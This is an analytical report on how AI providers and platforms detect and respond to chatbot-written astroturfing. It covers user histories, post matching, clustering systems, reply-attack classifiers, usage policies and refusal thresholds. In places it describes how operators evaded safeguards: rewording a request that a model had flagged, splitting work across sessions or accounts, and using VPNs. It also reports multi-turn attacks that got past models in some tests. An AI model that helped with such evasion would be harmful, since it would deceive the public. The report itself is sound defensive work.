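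Meta's quasi-independent Oversight Board put seven questions about political criticism to several chatbots. The board warned in its report of the danger of "extending illegitimate restrictions on freedom of expression globally", according to Fortune (2026). Treating critics of a particular government with extra suspicion could become such a restriction, even if the provider introduced it to stop foreign propaganda.

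A provider can check its neutrality by reversing the stance. If it would write twenty comments supporting the mayor, it should write twenty opposing the mayor when the requests are otherwise the same. This doesn't oblige it to write abuse or false accusations for anyone. It can still notice when a user's claims are inconsistent. A user who writes in Persian and wants a dozen tweets from invented Scots deserves a closer look, whether the tweets support independence or the Union.

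## What do the account's history and the posted replies add?

A closer look usually starts with the user's other requests. A batch of comments about the mayor could come from an operator, a press officer or a teacher, but they would ask a chatbot for different things over the following month. The teacher might want a worksheet, and the press officer a statement about parking. An operator has accounts to maintain and often reports to a client or a boss.

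### What else the user asked for

Several kinds of request have helped providers recognise operators, but honest users make all of them too.

| In the user's history | Operators who did this | Honest people who do it | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work reports and sales pitches | High Five's users pitched their commenting service to clients | Any PR agency | The report describes accounts that pose as members of the public |
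| Code for handling many logins | Data Center Bandwagon's users wanted to automate logins on several social networks | An agency that runs its clients' official pages | The code also makes new accounts look established or keeps changing their IP addresses |
| Lists of usernames and links | The same users had ChatGPT extract usernames and put X or YouTube links in front of them | Researchers tracking fake accounts, marketers listing influencers | The list assigns comments to accounts, or names backups for accounts that get suspended |
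| Prompts in a language that doesn't fit the claimed identity | Users with a supposed Hong Kong consultancy wrote like mainlanders | Immigrants, translators, international firms | The user also tells readers a false story about where the writer lives |
| One template in several accounts | The Bangladeshi fake-news program rotated through 29 Claude accounts | A class with the same homework, people who copied a prompt from a website | One person controls all the accounts |

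The Hong Kong case shows how easy it is to overrate such clues. OpenAI banned users who drafted emails in the name of employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, a company supposedly in Hong Kong. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. This is slight evidence that they were on the mainland, since plenty of people have moved from there to Hong Kong. They also worked mostly during mainland office hours, but Hong Kong is in the same time zone, so the hours don't distinguish the two places.

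A history can also show how a request changed. The Russian-speaking user who produced content for a radio station in the Central African Republic had Claude help score the station's journalists. According to Anthropic, when Claude pointed out that the scoring was partly political, the user gave that part a neutral label and carried on. Anyone who saw only the last version would have taken it for ordinary staff management. Honest users also reword requests, especially when a model has refused something harmless, so rewording is suspicious only if the harmful aim remains.

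Work reports sometimes reveal operations carried out without the provider's model. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, which the provider could not have learned from the refused request alone.

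But these reports are the operators' own account of their work, and operators have reasons to exaggerate. The dashboards used to manage the Malaysian network recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. A work report is therefore better evidence of what its author intended than of what happened.

Nor does ordinary work in the history clear anybody. In two of Anthropic's nine cases from September 2026, a functioning advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its normal business. The Kenyan user who wanted fifty political tweets at a time also turned a shop's promotion into supposedly spontaneous tweets, with a link in every fifth one. The Iranian users took more care to hide their location, using VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get access to Claude. They then repeatedly named their institutions in conversation and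 produced documents with official footers. (Plenty of people use VPNs for privacy or because their employer requires it, so the footers were the better evidence.)

Isak and Dressman (2026) make the general case in *Magnet* for grouping evidence by user instead of by conversation, because someone can divide a harmful project into sessions that each look harmless.

### Matching replies to posts

The most useful evidence usually comes from searching social media for the model's replies and looking at who posted them.

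Suppose the provider finds twelve of the mayor's twenty comments under the article about the high street, posted by twelve accounts within an hour of the request. It now knows how many names the replies were posted under and whether readers can see who is behind them, which it couldn't learn from the prompt. If it finds only one comment, posted on the mayor's official page, the press officer's explanation looks right.

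A match between a posted reply and one the chatbot wrote suggests that the chatbot's text was used only if the posted reply came later, because people also paste existing comments into a chatbot to have them translated or analysed. The wording also has to be distinctive. Two strangers might both write "Good on the mayor, keep going", but they are unlikely to both write the same sentence about a grandmother, a mobility scooter and the kerb outside the bakery. Several matches from one batch are stronger evidence than one, since anybody can copy a single good line.

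As with Fish Food's tweets, even a perfect match doesn't prove that the user controls the account. The account may also be open about who runs it. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that was identical to text Claude had written. The match confirmed that someone was using Claude to supply the outlet with text, but it wasn't evidence of a fake crowd, because Sputnik posted under its own name.

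A failed search tells the provider much less than a successful one. In another invented example, the provider searches for replies from every user who asked for a batch. It finds matches on accounts that hide their connection for 30 per cent of operators and for 0.1 per cent of everyone else, some of them unlucky people whose text a stranger copied. With the same base rate of 0.5 per cent:

match: LR = 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300, and the chance that the user is an operator rises to 60 per cent

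no match: LR = 70 ÷ 99.9 = 0.70, and the chance falls to 0.35 per cent

No match is weak evidence of innocence because so many things can prevent one:

- **Somebody edits the text.** Headlines similar to Claude's appeared on RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet, with slight changes. An exact search misses these, while a looser one finds more coincidences. Anthropic found only one other exact match for the former Sputnik editor behind that work, a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and it couldn't estimate how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.
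- **The text goes to a private channel.** People linked to the People's Mojahedin had an AI agent imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts as a guide to his style, and hold live conversations with his contacts. No public search would find those messages.
- **Nobody posts the text.** A surveillance company's user generated posts for more than 255 invented accounts. Anthropic caught the project early and didn't think that anyone had used the accounts.
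- **The accounts get their text elsewhere.** The operation against Japan's prime minister is one example, because its operators apparently used other models.

Investigators can sometimes overcome the last problem by studying how accounts interact. In late 2025, a group of X accounts began complaining that their ChatGPT data had leaked, which OpenAI says was entirely false. None of them seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models. But they repeatedly reposted accounts from the Tech and Tariffs campaign, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. Every account that quoted it looked fake, dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably one operation. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it was the target of the complaints, but X seems to have suspended the accounts without relying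 on OpenAI's judgment.

An investigation can also start with AI-written posts. In the International Burke Institute case, OpenAI first looked into some of these posts and only later discovered the wider operation.

### Grouping similar requests

A provider can't search the internet for every sentence that its model writes, so it needs some way of deciding where to look. Reading all the conversations is impossible as well as intrusive. Anthropic's early answer was Clio, a system that uses a language model to summarise conversations and then groups the summaries. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how it works:

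1. A model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as its language and what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups.
4. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
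5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio put 94 per cent into the right category, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so sorting the million reply-farming requests in the earlier example would cost about $490.

Clio's most relevant finding here was a spam network. It found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, decided they were working together, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexual role-play from Claude. Anthropic says it removed those accounts for coordinating, not for the content, since it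 doesn't usually ban people for a single violation.

An operator who splits the mayor's batch among twenty chatbot accounts, with one comment each, could show up in the same way. Clio compares meanings, so phrasing the twenty requests differently wouldn't prevent this. But if Friends of the Mayor emails its members to suggest they write something supportive, twenty real members might ask a chatbot for help that evening, and their requests would land in the same group. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't determine what a user intends. In 2024 Anthropic didn't ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

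The system also misses rare behaviour, because it looks for patterns that many conversations share. Some of what it finds has little to do with covert operations. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected kinds of abuse, but most of the election activity the company then removed was general campaign work.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a more targeted approach than Clio. After exposing the Kenyan campaign and several others, Anthropic built automated detectors for each operation's "behavioral signature", its characteristic way of working. Anthropic doesn't say whether Clio is part of these detectors. They should be good at spotting the same people when they return with a new account. They will probably be worse at finding operators who work in unfamiliar ways, which is what Clio was built to do.

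Academic work has focused on Clio's privacy. *Urania* (2025) presents a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the published summary. *CanaryBench* (2026) presents a stress test for private details that leak into group summaries, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about deliberately extracting private information from such summaries.

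These improvements help a company that wants to publish statistics about how people use its chatbot. They help much less with catching operators, because a summary that hides every user's identity also hides the operator's. Clio normally discards groups with only a few accounts, so the Kenyan user, who worked alone from one account, might never have appeared in it. For safety work, Anthropic therefore switched off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and let a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

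### Can a platform recognise planted replies?

A platform can compare every reply under a post and every account that wrote one, though it can't see the prompts. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) used Twitter data to test how much these comparisons reveal.

They started with 43 collections of tweets from state-backed operations, which Twitter released between 2018 and 2021 after suspending the accounts. The collections contained nearly 18 million replies to other people's tweets. The researchers called a tweet "targeted" if it got at least five direct replies from the suspended accounts. They admit that this threshold is arbitrary, but raising it to as many as twenty made little difference to the results. The typical targeted tweet got eight planted replies, fewer than half as many as the mayor's article would get. The typical planted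 reply came about three hours after the tweet. The targets were often journalists, officials and politicians.

The team then trained one classifier to distinguish targeted tweets from later tweets by the same people, which had at least five replies but none from the operation. Using the same people was sensible, because a classifier that compared politicians with ordinary users could have done well just by recognising politicians. The team trained another classifier to pick out the operation's accounts from all those that had replied to the targeted tweets.

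Both classifiers used the replies' links, hashtags and mentions, the likes, reposts and answers they received, how quickly they appeared, and how similar they were to one another in meaning. The account classifier also used each account's age, followers and activity. The operation's accounts had a median age of about four and a half months, compared with just over two years for other people's.

The AUC ("area under the curve") was 0.88 for tweets and 0.97 for accounts. For accounts, this is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen planted account a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier would get 1.

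As with Botometer, a high score for ranking doesn't mean that most of the flags are right. Pote and colleagues got the 0.97 on data with equal numbers of planted and ordinary accounts. Among the real repliers, 7,670 accounts belonged to operations and 874,248 did not. They also trained a version that they tested on that real mix:

| Measure | Equal numbers | Real mix |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.96 |
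| Flags that are right | 93% | 70% |
| Planted accounts found | 92% | 72% |

The AUC hardly changed, but the share of flags that were wrong rose from 7 to 30 per cent. With the real mix of planted and ordinary accounts, the classifier would find about 5,500 planted accounts and wrongly flag about 2,400 ordinary ones.

Even this test is favourable, because every account in it had replied to a tweet that the researchers already knew an operation had targeted. Planted accounts would be rarer in most of a platform's traffic. If they were ten times rarer and the classifier made errors at the same rate, only about 19 per cent of its flags would be right. Hudson Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) argue in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* that coordinated accounts are usually a tiny share of the total, while most earlier studies assume a much larger one.

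### Would it work on AI-written replies?

Nobody has shown that these classifiers work on replies written by chatbots. All the operations in the data ended before ChatGPT existed, and there are reasons to expect the classifiers to work less well on chatbot replies.

The account classifier's most important feature was how closely an account's replies resembled other replies to the same tweet. Rewording "well done, mayor" twenty ways wouldn't be enough to defeat it, because the software compared meanings. Replies that give different reasons would be harder to catch. For example, a nurse who sleeps better, a shopkeeper with more customers and a father who worries about traffic can each support the mayor for a different reason. A model writes such replies as easily as repetitive ones.

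The tweet classifier relied most on the likes, reposts and answers that replies received. Most of the targeted people in its data were targets of one Serbian campaign, whose accounts mainly boosted one another's posts, so planted replies got more engagement than ordinary ones, averaging 1.28 likes against 0.81. Many recent AI-written campaigns got almost no engagement, so a classifier that uses high engagement as a sign of planted replies might miss High Five's comments.

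The researchers also trained classifiers on one campaign and tested them on others. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a classifier finds more of the planted material and raises fewer false flags. The account classifiers often did well, with many scores above 0.8, although the one trained on the Serbia campaign scored only about 0.5 on several others. Pote and colleagues also conclude that the tweet classifier can generalise, which seems too generous. On evenly mixed data, flagging every tweet would give an F1 of about 0.67, and the tweet classifiers scored below that in 27 of the 30 tests on unfamiliar campaigns. Part of the problem may be the threshold each classifier used to separate targeted tweets from normal ones. A user could adjust it for a new campaign, but only with some examples from that campaign.

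A new test would need new data, which has become hard to get. Twitter's archive of influence operations was public until summer 2024. Pote writes in *Datasheet for “Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations”* that she collected the ordinary replies through Twitter's academic access in spring 2023, and that fetching the original tweets again would now be "prohibitively expensive". X could run the test, but outsiders could not verify the result.

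Other researchers look for coordinated timing. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues note that a single account in a campaign may look normal, and that investigators should look for groups whose timing is more similar than coincidence can explain. Timing helped expose LKM, the French advertising agency, whose supposedly independent news sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Comments are harder to judge by timing, because real people also rush to reply to breaking news at the same moment.

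Real activists often coordinate, so they can look coordinated on all of these measures. Pote and colleagues warn against calling anyone part of an influence operation based only on the classifier's output, and recommend that people check each case.

### X's 200,000 accounts

In August 2026 X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts that it suspected Chinese operators were running. X found that only about 200 of them had posted about data centres. Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* quotes the announcement as saying that some of these posts included AI-generated cartoons, but nobody has said how many of the 200,000 accounts used AI.

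The accounts that X showed had names such as Patricia Robinson and Kenneth Flores. They shared real news reports, including one from a local paper in Maryland, and added comments about who was paying for the data centres.

The pictures link this finding to OpenAI's. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, X's sample posts carried the same illustrations as OpenAI's June report on Data Center Bandwagon. The illustrations are unlikely to have been copied from that report, because the posts that Linvill traced from X's screenshots dated from January, months before OpenAI published it.

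OpenAI and X each had evidence the other lacked. OpenAI knew what the users had asked for, in which language, and that they had written plans for avoiding detection. Judging by the posts it could find, the campaign was small and hardly anyone noticed it. X could see that the accounts belonged to a far larger campaign, but it couldn't see the instructions used to generate the posts.

X didn't publish a list of the accounts or, as Engadget points out, reveal what the other 199,800 were doing. Those may have served the same operators, or a business that rents accounts to anyone who pays. X's finding also may not independently confirm OpenAI's, because X may have used the June report to decide where to look.

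### Privacy and the two halves of the evidence

Reading a user's history is far more intrusive than reading one request for comments, because the same account may contain a draft resignation letter, a list of symptoms and questions about a divorce. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which many people discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT despite clear reservations about its privacy. Their views on who should be able to see chats depended mostly on conditions such as consent and anonymity, neither of which can be met by a review meant to discover who is behind an account.

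The base rate makes this worse. If each request in the earlier example of large batches came from a different person, staff who opened the history behind every flag would look through the private conversations of nearly 20 innocent people for each operator they reached. Grouping software reduces the number of histories people have to read, but a model still has to process the conversations first, and some users will object to that too.

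Anthropic's safety runs of Clio left out certain trusted organisations whose contracts say that Anthropic won't retain their data. These terms help hospitals and law firms protect confidential information, but they also mean that an operator inside such an organisation would leave no history to examine.

Providers and platforms could learn more by pooling what they know, without exchanging whole conversations. A provider can search public posts for its model's text without telling anyone, but a platform that sees a suspicious reply needs the provider to check whether its model wrote it. Anthropic shares mostly "indicators" with platforms and other partners, such as web domains, account names and, for LKM, an identifier that tied its websites to one operator. A platform can use an account name to decide where to look, and the name reveals much less about a person than a year of chats would.

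Providers also act on tips from outside. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its service by someone it had apparently banned before, and told Anthropic. Anthropic then searched for similar activity in Kenya and found the user with the batches of fifty. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

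If OpenAI wrongly decides that a campaign volunteer is an operator and shares the name with other companies, the volunteer could lose accounts at several of them at once. Each company might then take the others' bans as confirmation, much as a reader might count twenty planted comments as twenty opinions.

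## How should a model and its provider respond?

A ban is the harshest response a provider has, and few reply-farming requests justify one. The model can write everything the user wants, write part of it, ask a question or decline. The choice depends partly on the provider's rules.

### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, comes closest to describing the problem. It bans fake personas and accounts that mislead people about where a message comes from, whether a human wrote it, or "how widely a view is held". The last phrase applies to the mayor's twenty commenters, even if everything they write is true. The policy gives sockpuppets, astroturfing and fake reviews as examples. It also bans hiding who sponsored a message meant to sway public opinion, building tools for deceptive campaigns, and selling such campaigns as a service.

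Anthropic already prohibited networks of fake accounts, but the old rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. The new section covers commercial as well as political deception. It also bans planting material for search engines or AI systems to find if that material misrepresents its origin. This ban would apply to the covert peptide advertising that Reddit moderators complained about.

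Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign content but now allows honest campaign writing. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found the blanket ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing, so the company narrowed it to uses that deceive people, disrupt elections or target particular voters. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the latest version also drops the blanket ban on personalised targeting but still forbids deceptive targeting.

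The policy also allows marketing, since it doesn't exclude any line of business as such. But it bans spam and getting around other platforms' terms, so a "reply guy" tool that breaks X's automation rules could also break Anthropic's, even if the account's owner is open about who they are. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) separately forbids using AI agents to create artificial engagement through likes or comments.

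OpenAI is stricter about campaigns. Its *Usage policies* (2026) ban political campaigning and lobbying as well as deceit, spam and impersonation. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The examples include posts and comments, and the rule applies to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign. Messages tailored to individuals or groups of voters are forbidden even if a person reviews each one before sending it. A campaign can still get help with a speech, talking points or a slogan that somebody will deliver. OpenAI says it intends these limits to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

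OpenAI has greatly relaxed its rules on tweet and Instagram generators. A February 2021 changelog entry clarified that developers could not use its models to build them at all.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans spam, "other deceptive actions", impersonating an individual, and passing off AI text as entirely human in order to deceive. It doesn't mention astroturfing or fake accounts. The impersonation rule may not cover Denise, because she is not a real individual, but the general ban on deception should.

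| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astroturfing | Bans it by name | Bans it by name in the campaign rules, and deceit generally | Bans deceptive actions generally |
| Bulk comments for a candidate, openly from the campaign | Allows them unless they break another rule | Bans them | Has no specific rule |
| Ordinary marketing copy | Allows it | Has no specific ban | Has no specific ban |
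| Spam | Bans it | Bans it | Bans it |
| Fiction and research | Exempts clearly disclosed fiction, satire and parody from its disinformation rule on fake personas | Allows research within its other rules | May make exceptions for artistic, scientific or educational work |

### Where "write 20 comments" falls

The mayor's request doesn't clearly break Anthropic's or Google's rules, because those rules depend on how the user plans to use the text. The same request would break several rules if an operator typed it, but none if a teacher did.

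OpenAI's campaign rule depends less on intent. If the mayor is standing for re-election, twenty supportive comments look like scaled campaign messaging, whoever asked for them. The rule covers generating such messages as well as distributing them, so read literally it could even apply to the teacher. If no election is coming, the rule may not apply, although someone might call comments about a council decision lobbying. OpenAI doesn't say how many comments count as "scale".

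The rules therefore determine how to respond to a known operator or a known teacher, but the model usually has to answer before it is clear which one is asking.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose a user asks for 30 comments on a news story, from invented residents who all take the same side. The earlier example of large batches began with odds of 1 to 199 that the user was an operator, and gave a batch of 30 or more a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose now that invented identities have a ratio of 20 and a fixed stance a ratio of 2. All these figures are invented, and the last two are deliberately much harsher than the 4 and 1.2 used earlier. Multiplying them gives:

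(1 ÷ 199) × 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 ÷ 199

Odds of 400 to 199 are a probability of about 67 per cent (400 ÷ 599). With the milder ratios, the odds for the same request would be 48 to 199, or 19 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these ratios, so a provider's estimate of 67 per cent would mostly reflect its own guesses.

The answer would be too high even if each ratio were right, because these features probably occur together in honest users' requests, as invented identities and natural prose do. A game maker or software tester often needs both thirty replies and a cast of characters, while someone who wants one good caption needs neither.

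In the invented example of a million requests, suppose 40 per cent of operators and 2 per cent of other users ask for invented identities, which gives the ratio of 20. Suppose also that 80 per cent of operators and 40 per cent of other users specify which side the replies should take, which gives the ratio of 2. If 10 per cent of the other users who want 30 or more replies ask for identities, and the share of operators who do so stays at 40 per cent, the ratio for identities falls from 20 to 4 in large batches.

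| Assumption about other users | Operators' requests with all three features | Other requests with all three | Chance that the user is an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size and identities are unrelated | 960 | 478 | 67% |
| People who want large batches more often want identities | 960 | 2,388 | 29% |

Correlation can also make a feature stronger evidence. Characters in a novelist's crowd usually disagree with each other, so a fixed stance may be stronger evidence in a request for thirty invented residents than in a request for one reply. If the ratio for a fixed stance rose from 2 to 3, the chance would be 38 per cent, still far below 67 per cent.

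Under any of these assumptions, a rule that required all three features would miss 4,040 of the 5,000 requests from operators.

### What each error costs

A provider can mistake an honest user for a deceptive one, or the reverse, and the harm depends on how it responds. Asking a question wastes a few seconds of an honest user's time. Refusing a bakery's request may send it to another chatbot. A ban can cut someone off from months of work, and if a company has built its product on the provider's API, the product stops working. Anthropic's former rule against campaign content blocked legitimate work along with deceptive work.

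A batch written for an undetected operator usually does little harm, judging by engagement. Like High Five's comments, most of the content Anthropic found in its nine influence cases drew little or no genuine reaction. But a batch aimed at one person, such as the comments about Mahrang Baloch, can do serious harm without going viral. An operator who gets one batch will also generally return for more.

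A provider can turn these costs into a rough threshold. Let *p* be the chance that the user is an operator, *C* the harm a response does if the user is honest, and *B* the harm it prevents if the user is an operator. The response does more good than harm when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

Suppose withholding invented identities from an honest user does half as much harm as withholding them from an operator prevents. The threshold for withholding them is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33 per cent. If wrongly banning someone does 19 times as much harm as banning an operator prevents, the threshold for a ban is 95 per cent. With these invented ratios, neither estimate of the probability that an operator made the request for thirty residents would justify a ban. The 67 per cent estimate would justify withholding the identities and the 29 per cent estimate would not, so whether to withhold them depends on whether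 the estimate accounts for the correlation.

| Chance that the user is an operator | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | A large batch with no other warning sign | Help, perhaps with fewer drafts |
| 5 to 33% | A large batch from invented residents on one side, after allowing for correlation | Ask who will post the comments, or offer drafts in the user's own voice |
| 33 to 95% | The same request, with the comments assigned to several real accounts | Decline the invented identities or the whole batch, and have someone review the account |
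| Over 95% | Matching posts on accounts that hide their connection, plus a work report describing the operation | Ban the user and offer an appeal |

A model gives similar answers to everyone who types similar words, so its answers amount to a threshold, even if nobody chose one and the model doesn't do this arithmetic during a conversation.

### The possible responses

| Response | What an honest user gets | What an operator gets |
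|---|---|---|
| Help fully | Everything | Everything |
| Offer a few drafts in the user's own voice | Enough to choose from | Some usable comments, and a reason to ask again |
| Ask who will post them | A short delay | A chance to lie |
| Decline invented identities | The comments, but no nurse or veteran | Plain comments that fake profiles can still post |
| Refuse | Nothing | Nothing from this model |
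| Help, and leave the decision to account review | Everything, though staff may read the history | The first batches, and possibly a ban later |

Offering a few drafts works well for someone who needs one comment, which probably describes most people, but it does little to stop anyone who wants many. At three drafts per request, an operator needs seven requests to get twenty comments, and software can send those in seconds. Three comments may also be enough for the operator. In their experiments, Donati and Song found effects from just two opposing comments under a post.

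Asking who will post the comments lets an honest user explain a request that looked odd. An operator can claim to be a teacher, but many exposed operators were surprisingly frank about their aims. If a self-described teacher's comments later turn up on twelve X accounts, the lie gives a reviewer much better evidence than the posts alone would. Questions work badly with software, which is built to receive a comment and may publish whatever it gets. The Digital Yard Signs network posted at least one refusal as a reply, so it might well have posted a question too. That would help to expose an operator, but it would also embarrass a café that uses the same kind of tool.

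A model that writes the replies but declines to invent identities for them withholds the part of the request that is hardest to use honestly in a real thread. This would have done little about Fish Food, whose accounts supplied their own names and faces. It would also frustrate a playwright who hadn't yet said the replies were for a play.

The most sensible reply to the mayor's bare request is probably three or four drafts in one voice, with an offer to write more once the user explains what they are for. If the teacher explains the lesson, the model can write all twenty. A model that accepts plausible explanations will sometimes help someone who is lying, but demanding proof would be worse, because a teacher has no easy way to prove that a lesson exists.

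Account review can use evidence that the model lacks, such as matching posts and earlier requests, but it should not treat every refusal as evidence against the user. Anthropic says that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not by itself mean that someone broke the rules. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close the account. According to Google's enforcement help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, confirmed violators get a notice, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions, which users can appeal. OpenAI offers appeals too. Appeals matter because even if a provider requires 95 per cent confidence before banning someone, one in twenty bans that only just meet that threshold could be wrong.

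### Three requests

Suppose a bakery owner writes, "The *Gazette* has asked readers to name the town's best bakery. Write 15 funny replies from us, under 12 words each." The model should write all fifteen, because the replies will carry the bakery's name and the owner will presumably post the funniest.

If the bakery asks for replies "from our regulars" instead of "from us", the answer changes because the bakery would be inventing customers, which Anthropic's policy treats like any other fake review. The model could instead write a counter sign asking real regulars to vote. The newspaper wants to know what people actually prefer, and some regulars may prefer the supermarket.

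**A campaign volunteer** writes, "I'm volunteering for Hale, who's standing for the council. Here's his opponent's post about bus lanes. Write 12 comments backing Hale for our volunteers to post." As in Impact, but on a smaller scale, real supporters would post comments that one person requested.

OpenAI's rules appear to forbid the batch because it consists of comments for a candidate, ready to hand out. They would allow talking points that volunteers use in their own remarks. Anthropic's rules don't forbid campaign comments, so Claude's response should depend on whether the volunteers will hide that the campaign organised them. A good reply under either policy would set out the case for Hale's position on bus lanes and suggest that volunteers write their own comments and mention the campaign. If the user answers that every comment will begin "Hale volunteer here", Claude could reasonably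 write all twelve, but ChatGPT should still decline.

OpenAI's line is easier to apply and catches more astroturfing, but it stops a small campaign from doing openly what a richer one can pay a copywriter to do. Anthropic's line lets the small campaign do this and relies more on what the user says. Either line should apply equally to Hale and Hale's opponent.

One request for a persona network lists 12 accounts, beginning with Denise, the retired nurse, and gives these instructions: "Write one comment on this article for each of the 12 accounts below, in character. Leave 5 to 20 minutes between posts. If an account gets suspended, give its comment to the backup."

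A game maker might want the characters and even the timings, but would hardly need backup accounts in case a real platform suspended the first ones. The model should refuse, and keep refusing if the user asks for "just the comments, without the names", because the user has already explained where the comments are going. It can say that it won't write for accounts posing as unrelated people. That tells an honest user enough to clear up a misunderstanding, without listing the details someone could delete before trying elsewhere. The provider should then review the user's account.

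If software had split this job into twelve calls, a model couldn't refuse Denise's calls without also refusing many playwrights, so the provider would have to notice that the calls belonged together.

### What Anthropic's election tests measure

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how Claude models handled requests of this general kind in a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate prompts. The harmful prompts included attempts to generate election misinformation, and the legitimate ones included requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time, or about one mistake in 600 prompts.

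Both models did less well in a separate test on influence operations, which simulated conversations where the user worked gradually towards a deceptive campaign over several turns. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 per cent of these conversations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90 per cent. Real operators can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of getting past Opus 4.7, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 46 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because failures probably cluster around particular tactics. Anthropic also adds monitoring once a model is in use.

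Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole campaign by themselves. With safeguards on, its latest models at the time refused nearly every task. With safeguards off, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. These results are from April 2026 and don't apply to later models.

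A model that wrongly refused 1 per cent of legitimate requests would still have about a 5 per cent chance of refusing none of 300 legitimate test prompts, so a perfect score does not rule out that error rate. In the invented million requests, it would mean 9,950 wrong refusals, nearly twice the number of requests from operators.

Some prompts can't be sorted into harmful and legitimate from their text alone. The mayor's batch could be either, depending on who sent it, so a test that needs one right answer per prompt has to leave it out or add a clue that real operators may not supply. A model could get a perfect score on such a test and still write polite comments for sockpuppets, because every request looks like ordinary campaign work.

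A more useful test for reply-farming would give the model ambiguous requests and record how many comments it writes, whether it invents identities, and whether it helps a mayor's critics as readily as the mayor's supporters. Another would split a persona network into separate calls and measure how many of those calls the provider's monitoring must process before it detects the network, though neither test would produce a simple percentage of right answers.

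### Do refusals just move operators elsewhere?

An operator who gets a refusal can go to another provider or run a model on their own machine. The best-documented example is the campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, which apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. According to OpenAI, the user asked for help in October 2025, after Takaichi criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments about her and complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents. The user returned with a status report about two weeks later. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the operators had probably turned to Chinese models on their own machines.

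Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said in September 2026 that some users had switched to open-source models when Claude's safeguards or the company's enforcement caused them too much friction, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. Klein was speaking mainly about surveillance, which needs far more capable software than writing a twelve-word comment does. Switching should be especially easy for reply-farmers, because Olejnik's small models, running on ordinary consumer hardware, could produce thousands of replies that kept to one stance.

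Yet many operators don't use the alternatives available to them. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from China, although they could have used Chinese models at home. OpenAI says it can't tell why. They may have found ChatGPT's English more convincing, or just liked it. Losing access would have inconvenienced them, if only by making them change their routine.

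Displacement weakens the case for refusing doubtful requests. If 80 per cent of refused operators get the same text elsewhere, a refusal prevents only a fifth of the harm. With the weights used for withholding identities, the threshold for refusing would rise from 33 per cent to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or 71 per cent. But if 80 per cent of honest users also find another model, a wrongful refusal does only a fifth of the harm too, and the threshold returns to 33 per cent. The objection therefore matters most where operators switch more easily than bakeries do, which is plausible because operators are more likely to run their own language models.

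The possibility that somebody else will write the comments is a weak argument against refusing the persona network. At 99 per cent confidence, refusing is worthwhile on any of these figures, and a provider has good reason not to write the comments itself.

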